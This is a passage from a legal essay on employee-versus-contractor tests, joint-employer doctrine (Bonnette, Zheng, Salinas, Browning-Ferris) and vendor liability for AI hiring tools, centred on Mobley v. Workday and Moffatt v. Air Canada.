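- It supervised the service by approving types of car, recommending routes and monitoring ratings. An experienced driver whose average stayed below 4.4 out of 5 could lose access to the app.
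- It kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other beyond a single trip.

Together, these features left drivers with little ability to earn more through skill or enterprise. In practice, they could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards. Drivers were free to choose when to work, but they were still workers while they were working. The court upheld a finding that they were working whenever they were logged in, within their licensed area and ready to accept trips.

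Lord Leggatt contrasted Uber with websites that take hotel bookings. Like Uber, these sites may impose standard terms, collect payments, deduct a fee and handle complaints. But each hotel sets its own price, decides what kind of service to offer and can do business with its guests again. The sites publish ratings to help customers choose, whereas Uber used them to manage its drivers. A company therefore does not become an employer just by owning the platform and writing the terms.

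### Free hours and only one app

Control concerns what a company can make a worker do or prevent her from doing, while dependence concerns how far her ability to earn rests on that company. Suppose a courier in a small town decides for herself when to work, but only one delivery app operates there. She has considerable control over her time, but she depends on the app for all her work. Uber's drivers were free to work for its competitors, so their case did not involve workers with no alternative.

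This does not necessarily make her an employee, or a "worker" in the British sense. If she sets her own prices, chooses her jobs and builds up regular customers, she resembles the hotels. She needs the platform to reach the public, but she runs a business and can make it more profitable. If the app fixes the price, hides the destination and assigns each customer, she is much closer to the Uber drivers. She can stop work at noon, but she cannot raise her pay per delivery. Whitaker House supports treating her as an employee under those conditions, because its members also chose their hours while the cooperative fixed their rates and decided which goods they made.

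The reason she has only one app also matters. Her lack of alternatives results from the company's control if it bars its couriers from working for rivals, but from the market if no rival has ever operated in her town. British courts can give weight to dependence even where there is little day-to-day control. Lord Leggatt cited an earlier case in which a solicitor who was a member of a law firm's partnership counted as a worker, essentially because she was an integral part of the firm and could not offer her services to anyone else.

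A customer can also closely control someone who does not depend on that customer economically. A couple may give their wedding photographer a timetable and a list of every picture they want, but she is still in business on her own account because she sets her fee and has other clients. These statutes protect people who sell their own labour, so it is a separate question whether a business that uses AI can be dependent in a comparable way.

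### A weighted test and a presumption

On 19 November 2026 the US Labor Department announced a final rule for distinguishing employees from contractors. *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026) describes an economic reality test much like one the Department adopted in 2021 and replaced in 2024. The rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back* (Gayed, 2026).

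The rule gives the most weight to two "core" factors: the company's control over the work, and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The proposal published in February also listed skill, permanence and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the Department considered the other factors "highly unlikely" to outweigh the two core factors combined.

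The small-town courier would still be a difficult case. Her freedom to choose her hours suggests she is a contractor. But Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026) explain that, under the proposal, the profit factor points to employment if a worker can earn more only by working longer or faster. If the app sets her prices, the two core factors may conflict, and the other factors could then matter.

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) also advised in the proposal, as in the 2021 rule, that what the parties do is more relevant than what their contract would allow. This principle helps a worker whose contract includes a right to refuse jobs if nobody could use that right in practice. It also helps a company that has reserved a power to discipline contractors but has never used it. In Russmedia, by contrast, powers that the marketplace had merely reserved counted against it.

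Supporters of the rule emphasise its clarity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association, argues that the rule will let companies hire contractors with confidence, and welcomes the additional worked examples. WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) reports a similar view from the law firm Michael Best. L&E Global's *DOL’s Proposed 2026 Independent Contractor Rule* reports that the Department criticised the 2024 rule for listing six factors without explaining how to weigh them.

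Two years earlier, the U.S. Department of Labor had argued the opposite in *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), describing the 2021 version as a departure from the test that it and the courts had long applied. In its published answers to questions about the 2024 rule, the Department objected specifically to giving two factors more weight in advance. Rutherford supports that objection, since the Supreme Court looked at the whole activity without ranking factors. Critics also worry about the effect on workers. DLA Piper (2026) expected that the proposed test could make contractor status easier to establish, especially in transport, delivery and technology platforms.

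Courts decide for themselves what the statute means, and the rule does not override state law. California, for example, uses an "ABC" test that presumes employment. To rebut the presumption, a company must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independently established trade.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, also uses a presumption. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Authorities must look primarily at how the work is actually performed, whatever the contract calls the relationship. This includes the platform's use of automated systems to monitor people and make decisions about them. If the facts indicate direction and control, the law presumes an employment relationship, and a platform that disagrees must prove otherwise.

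The European Commission originally proposed five criteria, any two of which would have triggered the presumption. The final text instead refers to direction and control as national law and practice define them, taking account of the Court of Justice's case law. The same app could therefore trigger the presumption in one country but not in another. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a state has not done so, a courier who sues a private platform has to rely mainly on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

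### The complaint about unpredictability

Businesses complain that tests with many factors are unpredictable. A company may learn that its contractors are employees only when it loses in court, and it may then owe years of back pay. The cases partly support this complaint. Two lower courts and three Supreme Court justices thought the Whitaker House members were not employees. In Autoclenz, the first tribunal found that the cleaners were employees, an appeal tribunal held that they were only "workers", and two higher courts agreed with the first tribunal. The tax authority had earlier leaned towards treating them as self-employed. The judges in Pilgrim Equipment conceded that the test does not easily resolve close cases.

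Appeals make the problem look worse than it is, however, because people seldom pay to litigate a case when all the evidence favors one side. Making the contractual label decisive would be more predictable, but mainly for the company that writes the contract, since it could choose the result. Giving two factors most of the weight carries a milder form of the same risk, because a company that knows which facts matter most can change them and leave the worker just as dependent. For example, it might stop setting schedules but still fix every price.

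A presumption of employment deals with uncertainty differently, by leaving the test broad but settling who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. It makes sense to put that burden on the platform, because it holds the records of prices, ratings, refused jobs and deactivated accounts. A company that is honestly unsure of its workers' status can also change how it works. A delivery app that lets couriers set their prices and keep their own customers has a much better case that they are independent than one that adds another disclaimer to its terms.

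## Joint employment: actual, reserved and indirect control

Many people work under the direction of a business that did not hire them. A builder brings in a subcontractor's crew to hang drywall, and a recycling plant takes its sorters from a staffing agency. The subcontractor or agency is clearly an employer. US law can also treat the builder or the plant as a joint employer, a second business that is responsible as an employer for workers another business hired. The economic reality test determines whether a worker is in business for herself. In joint employment cases, it is usually settled that she is not, and the question is how many businesses employ her. These cases are useful for thinking about AI agents because several companies may each have some say over the same piece of work.

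Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, joint employers share responsibility for unpaid wages and must count a worker's hours together. Suppose a man works 25 hours in a week for a subcontractor and another 20 for the builder. Overtime starts after 40 hours, so they owe him five hours of overtime if they are joint employers and none if they are unconnected. The National Labor Relations Act, which protects the right to form a union, instead requires a joint employer to bargain with the union over the working conditions it controls.

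The Fair Labor Standards Act defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work". Congress took the phrase from state child labour laws, which had covered businesses that hired children through middlemen. Congress did not explain when a second business permits the work, and the federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have given different answers.

### Three appeals courts, three tests

The Ninth Circuit's *Bonnette v. California Health and Welfare Agency* (1983) concerned workers who looked after elderly and disabled people at home under a public programme. The court held that the State of California and three counties jointly employed them. It asked whether the alleged employer:

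- had the power to hire and fire the workers
- supervised and controlled their schedules or conditions
- decided how, and how much, they were to earn
- kept their employment records

A business that does all four is hard to describe as anything but an employer. The Ninth Circuit still applied the test in 2022, when it held that Los Angeles County was a joint employer of home-care workers. The test is less useful when a business leaves these powers to a subcontractor and controls the work by other means.

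Twenty-six garment workers in New York's Chinatown claimed that Liberty Apparel was such a business. Liberty designed clothes, cut the fabric and sent the pieces to as many as forty assembly contractors, which hired people to stitch them. The workers sued Liberty and six contractors for unpaid minimum wages and overtime, but the contractors had closed or could not be found, so only Liberty was left. A trial judge applied the four Bonnette factors and dismissed the federal wage claims because Liberty did not hire the workers, control their schedules, set their pay or keep their records.

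Judge Cabranes (2003), in *Ling Nan Zheng v. Liberty Apparel Company Inc*, held for the Second Circuit that those factors can be enough to prove joint employment, but that their absence cannot disprove it. He pointed to Rutherford, where the slaughterhouse was an employer although a crew leader hired and paid the meat boners. Because they worked for no other plant and split its payments equally, the plant in effect set their wages. Cabranes called this "functional control" and drew six factors from the case:

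- whether the work used Liberty's premises and equipment
- whether the contractors had a business that could move as a unit from one customer to another
- whether the workers did a single job that was integral to Liberty's production process
- whether one contractor could replace another without any real change in the work
- how far Liberty supervised the workers
- whether they worked only or mainly for Liberty

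The workers said 70–75% of their work was for Liberty, while Liberty's co-owner said 10–15%. They said Liberty representatives visited two to four times a week and urged them to work faster, while he described brief quality checks. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the wider test. A jury later found Liberty was a joint employer, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010.

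The third test comes from a dispute in Maryland. Four drywall installers worked for J.I. General Contractors, a subcontractor that took nearly all its work from a larger firm, Commercial Interiors. Commercial's foremen recorded the installers' hours, held meetings most mornings on what to do and how, and made them redo poor work. Commercial supplied most of the tools, although its contract required J.I. to do so. The installers wore Commercial's logo and were told to say they worked for it. The trial judge nevertheless dismissed the claim against Commercial, because subcontracting was a recognised arrangement and the companies had not adopted it to evade the law.

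Judge Wynn (2017), in *Mario Salinas v. Commercial Interiors, Inc*, rejected that reasoning for the Fourth Circuit, holding that two companies can sign an honest contract and still be joint employers. He also thought other courts had examined the wrong relationship. *Bonnette* and the tests built on it examine the worker's relationship with each company separately, so two companies could divide an employer's powers until neither seemed to have enough of them to be an employer.

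The Fourth Circuit therefore first asks whether the companies are "not completely disassociated" with respect to the worker, a phrase from a Labor Department regulation then in force. Companies meet that description if they share, allocate or jointly determine the essential terms of the job. The court then applies the economic reality test to their combined influence.

Wynn listed six factors for the first step. Two concern the companies' shared powers to supervise the worker and to hire, fire or change the terms of the job. Two more concern the companies' links through a long business relationship and through common ownership or management. The last two are who controls the premises and who performs an employer's usual functions, such as running the payroll and providing tools. A single factor can be enough if the facts behind it are strong. However, Wynn noted that Commercial would also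 have been a joint employer under Bonnette, so the facts of Salinas did not require a new test.

DirecTV, which faced a claim under the same test, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear its case. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2017), it argued that the Fourth Circuit had rejected the standards of eight other circuits. The Court declined, so the result can still depend on where the workers sue.

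### One hotel under the three tests

Suppose a hotel contracts out its room cleaning. The cleaning company hires and pays the cleaners, keeps the payroll records, and has been underpaying overtime. The hotel provides the trolleys and linen. Each morning its head housekeeper tells the company's supervisor which rooms to clean and in what order, and during the day she hurries the cleaners along. The cleaners work only at this hotel, and most of them stayed when it replaced its previous contractor.

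If a court considers only the four Bonnette factors, the hotel has a good defence. It has some control over working conditions, but the cleaning company does the hiring, paying and record-keeping. Under Zheng, all six factors favour treating the hotel as a joint employer. Salinas leads to the same result because the two companies share supervision and divide an employer's other functions between them.

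Now suppose the crew serves five hotels, travels between them as a unit and brings its own equipment. The head housekeeper no longer speaks to the cleaners during their shifts, but once a month the hotel and the cleaning company meet to agree on the cleaners' shifts and the minutes allowed for each room. Most of the Zheng factors now favour the hotel, because the crew belongs to a real business with other customers. Under Salinas the monthly meeting matters more, because the two companies use it to decide together how long and how fast the cleaners work.

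| Test | What it looks for | Is the hotel a joint employer of cleaners who work only there? | Is it one if the crew serves five hotels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnette | An employer's usual powers in the hotel's own hands | Probably not | Probably not |
| Zheng | Functional control through the way the work is organised | Probably | Probably not |
| Salinas | Terms that the two companies settle between them | Probably | Possibly |

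The last answer is only "possibly" because Wynn warned that setting the start and finish times for a whole building site may not alone make a general contractor a joint employer. The other two lists are also open-ended, so a judge applying Bonnette or Zheng could consider the monthly meeting too.

### Unused rights and orders passed through others

Courts also have to decide what kinds of control count. Actual control is control that a business exercises, as Commercial did when its foremen made the installers redo their work. Reserved control is control that a business has the right to exercise, whether or not it ever does. Browning-Ferris, which ran a recycling plant, reserved control through a contract that let it reject any agency worker "for any or no reason". Indirect control is exercised through an intermediary. In a 2004 case about a Dunkin' Donuts distribution centre, a warehouse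 supervisor gave his opinion of job applicants to the labour contractor, which generally followed it.

Control can be both actual and indirect. Commercial's foremen often passed their complaints to J.I.'s supervisors, who translated them into Spanish for the installers. Wynn gave little weight to the fact that the foremen had not spoken to the installers directly.

The Browning-Ferris case became the main test of whether reserved and indirect control should count. The company employed about 60 people at its plant in Milpitas, California, and a staffing agency, Leadpoint, supplied about 240 more, mostly to sort material on conveyor belts and clean the area around them. The contract gave Leadpoint sole responsibility for pay rates, discipline and dismissal. But it also required drug tests, and Leadpoint needed approval to pay its workers more than Browning-Ferris paid its own for similar tasks.

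Browning-Ferris set the shifts and decided each day which belts would run. One of its supervisors once emailed Leadpoint to request the "immediate dismissal" of two workers who had been passing a bottle of alcohol. Leadpoint sent both for testing, then dismissed one and moved the other to a different company's site.

In 2013 a union asked to represent the Leadpoint workers, naming both companies as their employers. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that administers US union law, had for years counted control only if a company had actually exercised it, and done so directly. In *Browning-Ferris Industries* (2015), the NLRB dropped both requirements by three votes to two and found the companies to be joint employers. The two dissenting members objected that businesses had arranged their contracts in reliance on the old standard.

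The D.C. Circuit, in *Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2018), agreed that reserved and indirect control can both be relevant. Judge Patricia Millett cited more than a century of decisions that identified an employer by its right to control the work, whether or not it used that right. Browning-Ferris's own lawyer conceded that the NLRB could consider such a right. Millett reasoned that if indirect control were ignored, a company could avoid being treated as an employer by making every decision about the work and having a staffing agency's supervisors merely relay its orders to the workers.

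The court added that control counts only if it concerns the essential terms and conditions of the workers' employment, as opposed to the routine terms of a contract between companies. Detailed instructions to the sorters might qualify, but a request for enough people to run four belts or a general cap on the contract's cost would not. The NLRB had not separated the two kinds of evidence, so the court sent the case back. It left open whether reserved control could be enough on its own, because Browning-Ferris had exercised some control as well.

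Judge Raymond Randolph dissented. He thought the majority had misstated the common law and added to the uncertainty, and should have waited for a rule the NLRB was then drafting. When the case returned to the NLRB, the agency declined to treat Browning-Ferris as a joint employer. The D.C. Circuit (2022) vacated those orders too, so the workers still had no final answer nine years after the union filed its petition.

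### Why quality and safety standards are not enough

Cabranes held that supervision to enforce a contract's terms on quality and delivery "has no bearing" on joint employment, since every business that buys a service checks what it receives. If checking alone created employment, a homeowner who complained about the paintwork would employ the decorator's staff. Cabranes cited a Ninth Circuit decision that Air France did not jointly employ ground workers at San Francisco airport, even though its representatives had directly supervised many of them and trained some.

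The exception makes sense because a quality standard describes a result. If the hotel refuses to pay for rooms with dirty bathrooms, the cleaning company can still decide how many people to send, when they work and what they earn. Safety rules govern conduct during the work, but a site with several contractors needs one set for everyone. If a hard-hat rule alone made a builder everyone's employer, the builder would have a reason not to impose one. Wynn accepted that site-wide safety rules may not create joint employment without other evidence.

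Commercial relied on this exception and lost. It described its foremen's supervision as quality control, but besides inspecting finished walls, the foremen had given the installers daily instructions about pace and method. A standard can also be so detailed that it works as an order. If the hotel requires each cleaner to finish fourteen rooms per shift, it has fixed the pace of the work and perhaps the length of the day, even if it calls the requirement a quality standard.

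### Rules that change with the administration

Two federal agencies make rules on joint employment, the NLRB for union law and the Labor Department for wages. Both have changed their positions when the presidency changed parties. A Democratic majority issued the NLRB's 2015 decision, and a Republican majority overruled it in Hy-Brand in December 2017. The agency had to withdraw Hy-Brand two months later because one of the members who voted had been a shareholder in the law firm that represented Leadpoint.

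In 2020 the NLRB issued a rule that required substantial direct and immediate control for joint-employer status and treated reserved and indirect control only as supporting evidence. It adopted a broader rule in 2023, under President Biden, but a federal court in Texas struck that rule down before it took effect. In February 2026 the NLRB formally restored the 2020 text to its regulations.

The Labor Department also issued a rule in 2020. Western Growers' *Joint Employers Under the FLSA* traces the rule's four factors to Bonnette. But the Bonnette factor was whether a company had the power to hire and fire, while the rule's was whether it "hires or fires", and under the rule a reserved power could not be enough by itself. A group of states sued, and in *New York v. Scalia* a federal judge in Manhattan held that the rule's test for companies that use another company's workers conflicted with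 the statute. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* quotes the judge's finding that the rule was also "arbitrary and capricious". The Department rescinded the rule in 2021 without replacing it, which also left no regulation containing the phrase on which Salinas had relied.

In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor proposed a new rule, *NPRM Joint Employer Status Under FLSA, FMLA, MSPA* (2026), with the same four factors, including whether a company "hires or fires" the worker. Other facts may matter, but if all four factors point the same way, there is a "substantial likelihood" that they settle the question. The trial judge in Zheng found that Liberty met none of the four factors, so on that view of the facts it would probably not have been a joint employer under the proposed rule. A company's reserved control may also count, but it is "less indicative"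 than control it has exercised.

The proposal would also exclude some facts entirely, including operating as a franchisor, setting quality standards, supplying a sample employee handbook, and certain contract terms on safety, background checks and harassment. This goes further than Salinas, where a site's safety rules could still support a case alongside other evidence.

The Department had not issued a final version of the proposal by late November. Comments closed on 22 June, and HR Law Watch's *DOL's Joint Employer Proposal* (2026) still described it as pending in July. The Department's November rule covers only contractor status. Even after a final joint-employer rule, Zheng and Salinas would remain important in their own circuits.

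### Franchisors and worker advocates

Franchisors have a strong interest in a narrow test. A fast-food chain licenses its name and methods to local owners, who hire their own staff. The chain has to police quality to protect its trademark, and franchisors argue that under a broad test this ordinary supervision counts as evidence that they are joint employers. They say a broad test would force them to give local owners less help with training and employment policies, or to take over more of the business themselves. Sean Redmond of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the NLRB was using Browning-Ferris to expose more companies to unionisation, and pointed to the board's case against McDonald's.

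The exception for quality standards already deals with much of this objection. A chain that specifies the recipe and inspects the kitchen is setting standards for its product. If it also decides how many people work each shift, it is helping to set their terms of employment and has a weaker claim to the exception.

Worker advocates argue that narrow tests let companies benefit from subcontracted labour without being responsible for the wages. The National Employment Law Project's *NELP Amicus Brief Salinas v Commercial Interiors* (2016), filed in support of the drywall installers, argued that the growth of subcontracting made a clear standard more important. It added that joint employers could still choose their contractors and require indemnities from them. Wynn likewise reasoned that joint employment costs a company nothing extra if its contractors obey the law. A company can protect itself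 by dealing only with substantial contractors, or by holding back part of the price until a contractor has paid its workers.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to labour unions, estimates that the 2026 proposal could cost at least 595,000 workers a total of at least $3.7 billion a year (Gruenberg 2026, *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly*). The Labor Department expects its proposal to reduce compliance and litigation costs and to help workers understand their rights. Both predictions could be correct, because a simpler test could save companies legal fees and still leave some workers unable to recover their wages. In Zheng, the garment workers had no contractor left to sue, so their claim depended on whether Liberty was also their employer.

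## What courts and statutes have decided about AI so far

The most developed American case on responsibility for an AI system's decisions is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software. Like the garment workers in *Zheng*, the plaintiffs are suing a company one step removed from the one that dealt with them, in this case the software's vendor rather than the employers that rejected their job applications. No court has decided whether the software discriminated, but Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has ruled several times on when a vendor can be an employer's legal agent. Her answer depends on what the software does in the hiring process.

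### An applicant sues the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform, and he says he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., according to Karasik, Maatman and Schaller in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

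Workday runs the part of an employer's website where people apply for jobs, and it sells tools that help recruiters sort the applications. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's résumé, compares them, and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two other tools came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Each employer chooses which tools to switch on. The tools are simpler than AI agents because they do not plan their own steps towards a goal, but employers use them to hand over part of a hiring decision.

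Federal statutes prohibit hiring discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and other grounds. The best known, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability statutes have similar provisions. Mobley's surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a screening method disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if unintentionally.

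Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and he had not adequately alleged that Workday did. But she held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it functions they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Otherwise, she reasoned, an employer could escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

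Lin also explained which software would not make its vendor an agent. If a recruiter sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because the recruiter chose the rule and the program merely applied it. Seyfarth notes that the court put email systems in the same category. Workday's software was different, according to Mobley, because it took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. It made no difference that AI did this work, because Lin thought that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones would "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

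A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The July 2024 ruling therefore established that a vendor could be an agent on the facts alleged, without deciding whether Workday was one.

### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a lawsuit that others with the same claim can choose to join. It covered applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Workday argued that nobody could belong to this group because it did not recommend or screen out anyone.

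In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin answered partly with Workday's own statements. Workday's website had offered to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and the company had described the skills ratings in its answers to the plaintiffs' questions. Even if the software could not reject anyone automatically, it could take part in a decision without making it alone. An applicant could therefore count as having been denied a recommendation if the software sent the employer a rating of "low".

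The order applies the spreadsheet comparison to each applicant. An applicant belongs to the group only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her, and either the employer received an unfavourable result or the software rejected her automatically. She is outside the group if the employer alone chose the criteria, even though Workday's software applied them.

Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the estimate did not account for the limits in the collective's definition and that "widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she extended the collective to the HiredScore tools, although Workday had argued that they were a separate product on a separate platform. Workday could exclude a customer only by showing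 that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

The 2026 orders mostly concerned narrower points. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Bussing summarises that order's importance as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The point could still matter on appeal because, according to HR Dive, Workday could cite decisions by two federal appeals courts in its favour. In the summer, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

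In May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling matters for functional tests because they depend on evidence of what the software does, and the vendor may hold some of the best evidence under legal privilege.

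In June Lin considered claims under California's discrimination law. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Following a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, she held that a business agent is directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. An applicant can therefore sue the vendor for its own conduct without first proving a case against each employer.

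### The position in late 2026

The applicants have asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to refuse, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

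Workday also says that about 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the challenged tools and nearly 500 had not, yet the applicants reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply. If that is right, repeated rejections do not show that the software caused any of them. The applicants would need statistics comparing how older and younger people fared under the tools, and Workday says the data their expert received contains no ages. Lin has not ruled on any of this, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

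The argument about judging one job at a time shows a problem with functional tests. The more a company's responsibility depends on what actually happened, the harder it may be for people to sue together, and few rejected applicants could afford to sue a large vendor alone. Lin answered in 2025 that everyone in the group shared the question of whether the AI disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its results. That answer works better for discrimination than for agency, because it is hard to see what an employer delegated if its recruiter never looked at the scores.

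### Chang's "functional control inversion"

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and is subject to the principal's control. Both must consent. The control requirement complicates claims against AI vendors. An employer cannot see the rules Workday's software uses to score applicants or supervise the scoring as it happens. Workday could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor because it has taken over so much of the work.

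Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) proposes "functional control inversion" as a way around this problem. The employer hands moment-to-moment screening to the vendor but keeps the right to switch off a tool, reconfigure it, audit its results, override a recommendation or cancel the contract. Under the Restatement, a right to control can be enough even if the principal never uses it, and calling the vendor an independent contractor does not settle the matter. Chang finds the same reasoning in Lin's July 2024 ruling, although the ruling does not use the term.

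In the joint employment cases, Browning-Ferris's reserved powers over Leadpoint's workers were evidence that Browning-Ferris itself was responsible. Here the employer's similar reserved powers help make its supplier responsible, because they show that the supplier was acting for the employer.

Some of the powers on Chang's list are weak evidence of agency. A right to cancel does not establish it, since a householder can dismiss a plumber who is not her agent. The right to reconfigure the software or override its results is closer to the control the Restatement describes, which is a power to give further instructions once the work is under way. An employer that can only accept a standard tool or leave it switched off has much less of that power. Chang does have an answer, because agency may need little control. One federal appeals court has described the necessary amount as "minimal" and contrasted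 it with the greater control that makes someone an employee.

Chang distinguishes agents from suppliers by how much weight the software carries in the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human reads their applications, but not if it supplies a searchable database without scores. Tools that make recommendations to recruiters fall between these cases. Chang would treat the vendor of such a tool as an agent if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations, even though they remain free to disagree. An applicant who has not yet seen internal records might cite as evidence the vendor's advertised savings in recruiters' time, or figures showing that nobody below a certain score got an interview.

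Chang applies the same idea outside hiring. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has not delegated anything to the developer. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, in 2025. A journalist had chosen the question, read ChatGPT's false answer, and recognised it as false within about an hour and a half. In Chang's explanation, the journalist still decided what to believe, but the court did not apply a test of agency.

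Much of the essay is about whether Mobley's theory can survive a change in administrative law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII and had supported Mobley in a 2024 brief, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Chang argues that neither event affects the agency theory. Title VII does not define "agent", and under a 1992 Supreme Court decision such an undefined term normally keeps its common-law meaning. The argument is persuasive on this point, but courts could still disagree with Chang about what the common law requires.

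Vendors may also object that the theory would ruin companies that sell software by subscription. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced similar liability for decades, that suppliers of simple tools would be exempt, and that vendors and employers can still use indemnities to decide who ultimately pays.

California has put a version of the rule into regulations. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have counted as an agent anyone who takes over "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on that employer's behalf, even if software makes some or all of the decisions. California finished its rule after Lin's ruling, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were writing a complaint for Lin to read, so the three reached the same position less independently than Chang suggests. But the regulation has its own legal force in California and would remain in effect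 if an appeals court read Title VII more narrowly.

### The vendor and its software

Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole reporter, or lead drafter, denies that an AI agent is the legal agent of its developer or its user, which at first seems to contradict Chang's position. In her forthcoming article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, reviewed in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), she describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency is a relationship between two persons. An agent has to consent, owes the principal loyalty, and can be liable for the losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software cannot meet these conditions however independently it operates.

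Lin and Chang mainly address a different question. Workday, Inc. is a company, so it can enter an agreement, owe duties and pay damages, none of which its software, Candidate Skills Match, can do. A court could accept everything DeMott argues about the software and still hold that Workday was the employers' agent, because Workday used its own tool to do work the employers had delegated to it.

| Question | Lin and Chang | DeMott |
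|---|---|---|
| Can a company that supplies AI be its customer's legal agent? | Yes, if the customer delegates a function to it and keeps enough control | Her objection concerns software, so it does not exclude this |
| Can the software itself be a legal agent? | Some of their wording suggests so, but their results do not require it | No, because it is not a person |

The two sides conflict over some of the language. Chang's essay ends by claiming that "the algorithm was always the agent". Taken literally, that is the mistake DeMott warns against, and it would have odd consequences. The law generally treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent knows, so if the software were an agent, an employer might count as knowing everything the model could infer from a résumé, such as an applicant's illness. DeMott thinks a rule of this kind could simplify litigation over opaque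 systems. Mik is more cautious, because the rule was made for knowledge in human minds and what a model "knows" is difficult to extract.

DeMott's account also leaves open who was using the tool. When an employer switches on Candidate Skills Match, one can say that the employer is using a product it bought, like a spreadsheet, or that Workday is using the product on the employer's behalf. Under Lin's test, the answer depends on who supplied the criteria and who took part in the decision.

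DeMott would keep one part of agency law, the doctrine of apparent authority, for cases in which a company presents software to the public as acting for it. Under this doctrine, a principal is bound by what it leads outsiders to reasonably believe about an agent's powers, whatever instructions it gave in private. Mik doubts that the doctrine is necessary, because if the software is a tool, the business that uses it is responsible anyway. Mik adds that a customer on a shop's website may not think of the shop and its chatbot as separate parties.

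### Air Canada and Amazon

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, illustrates Mik's point. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused him the reduction.

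Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

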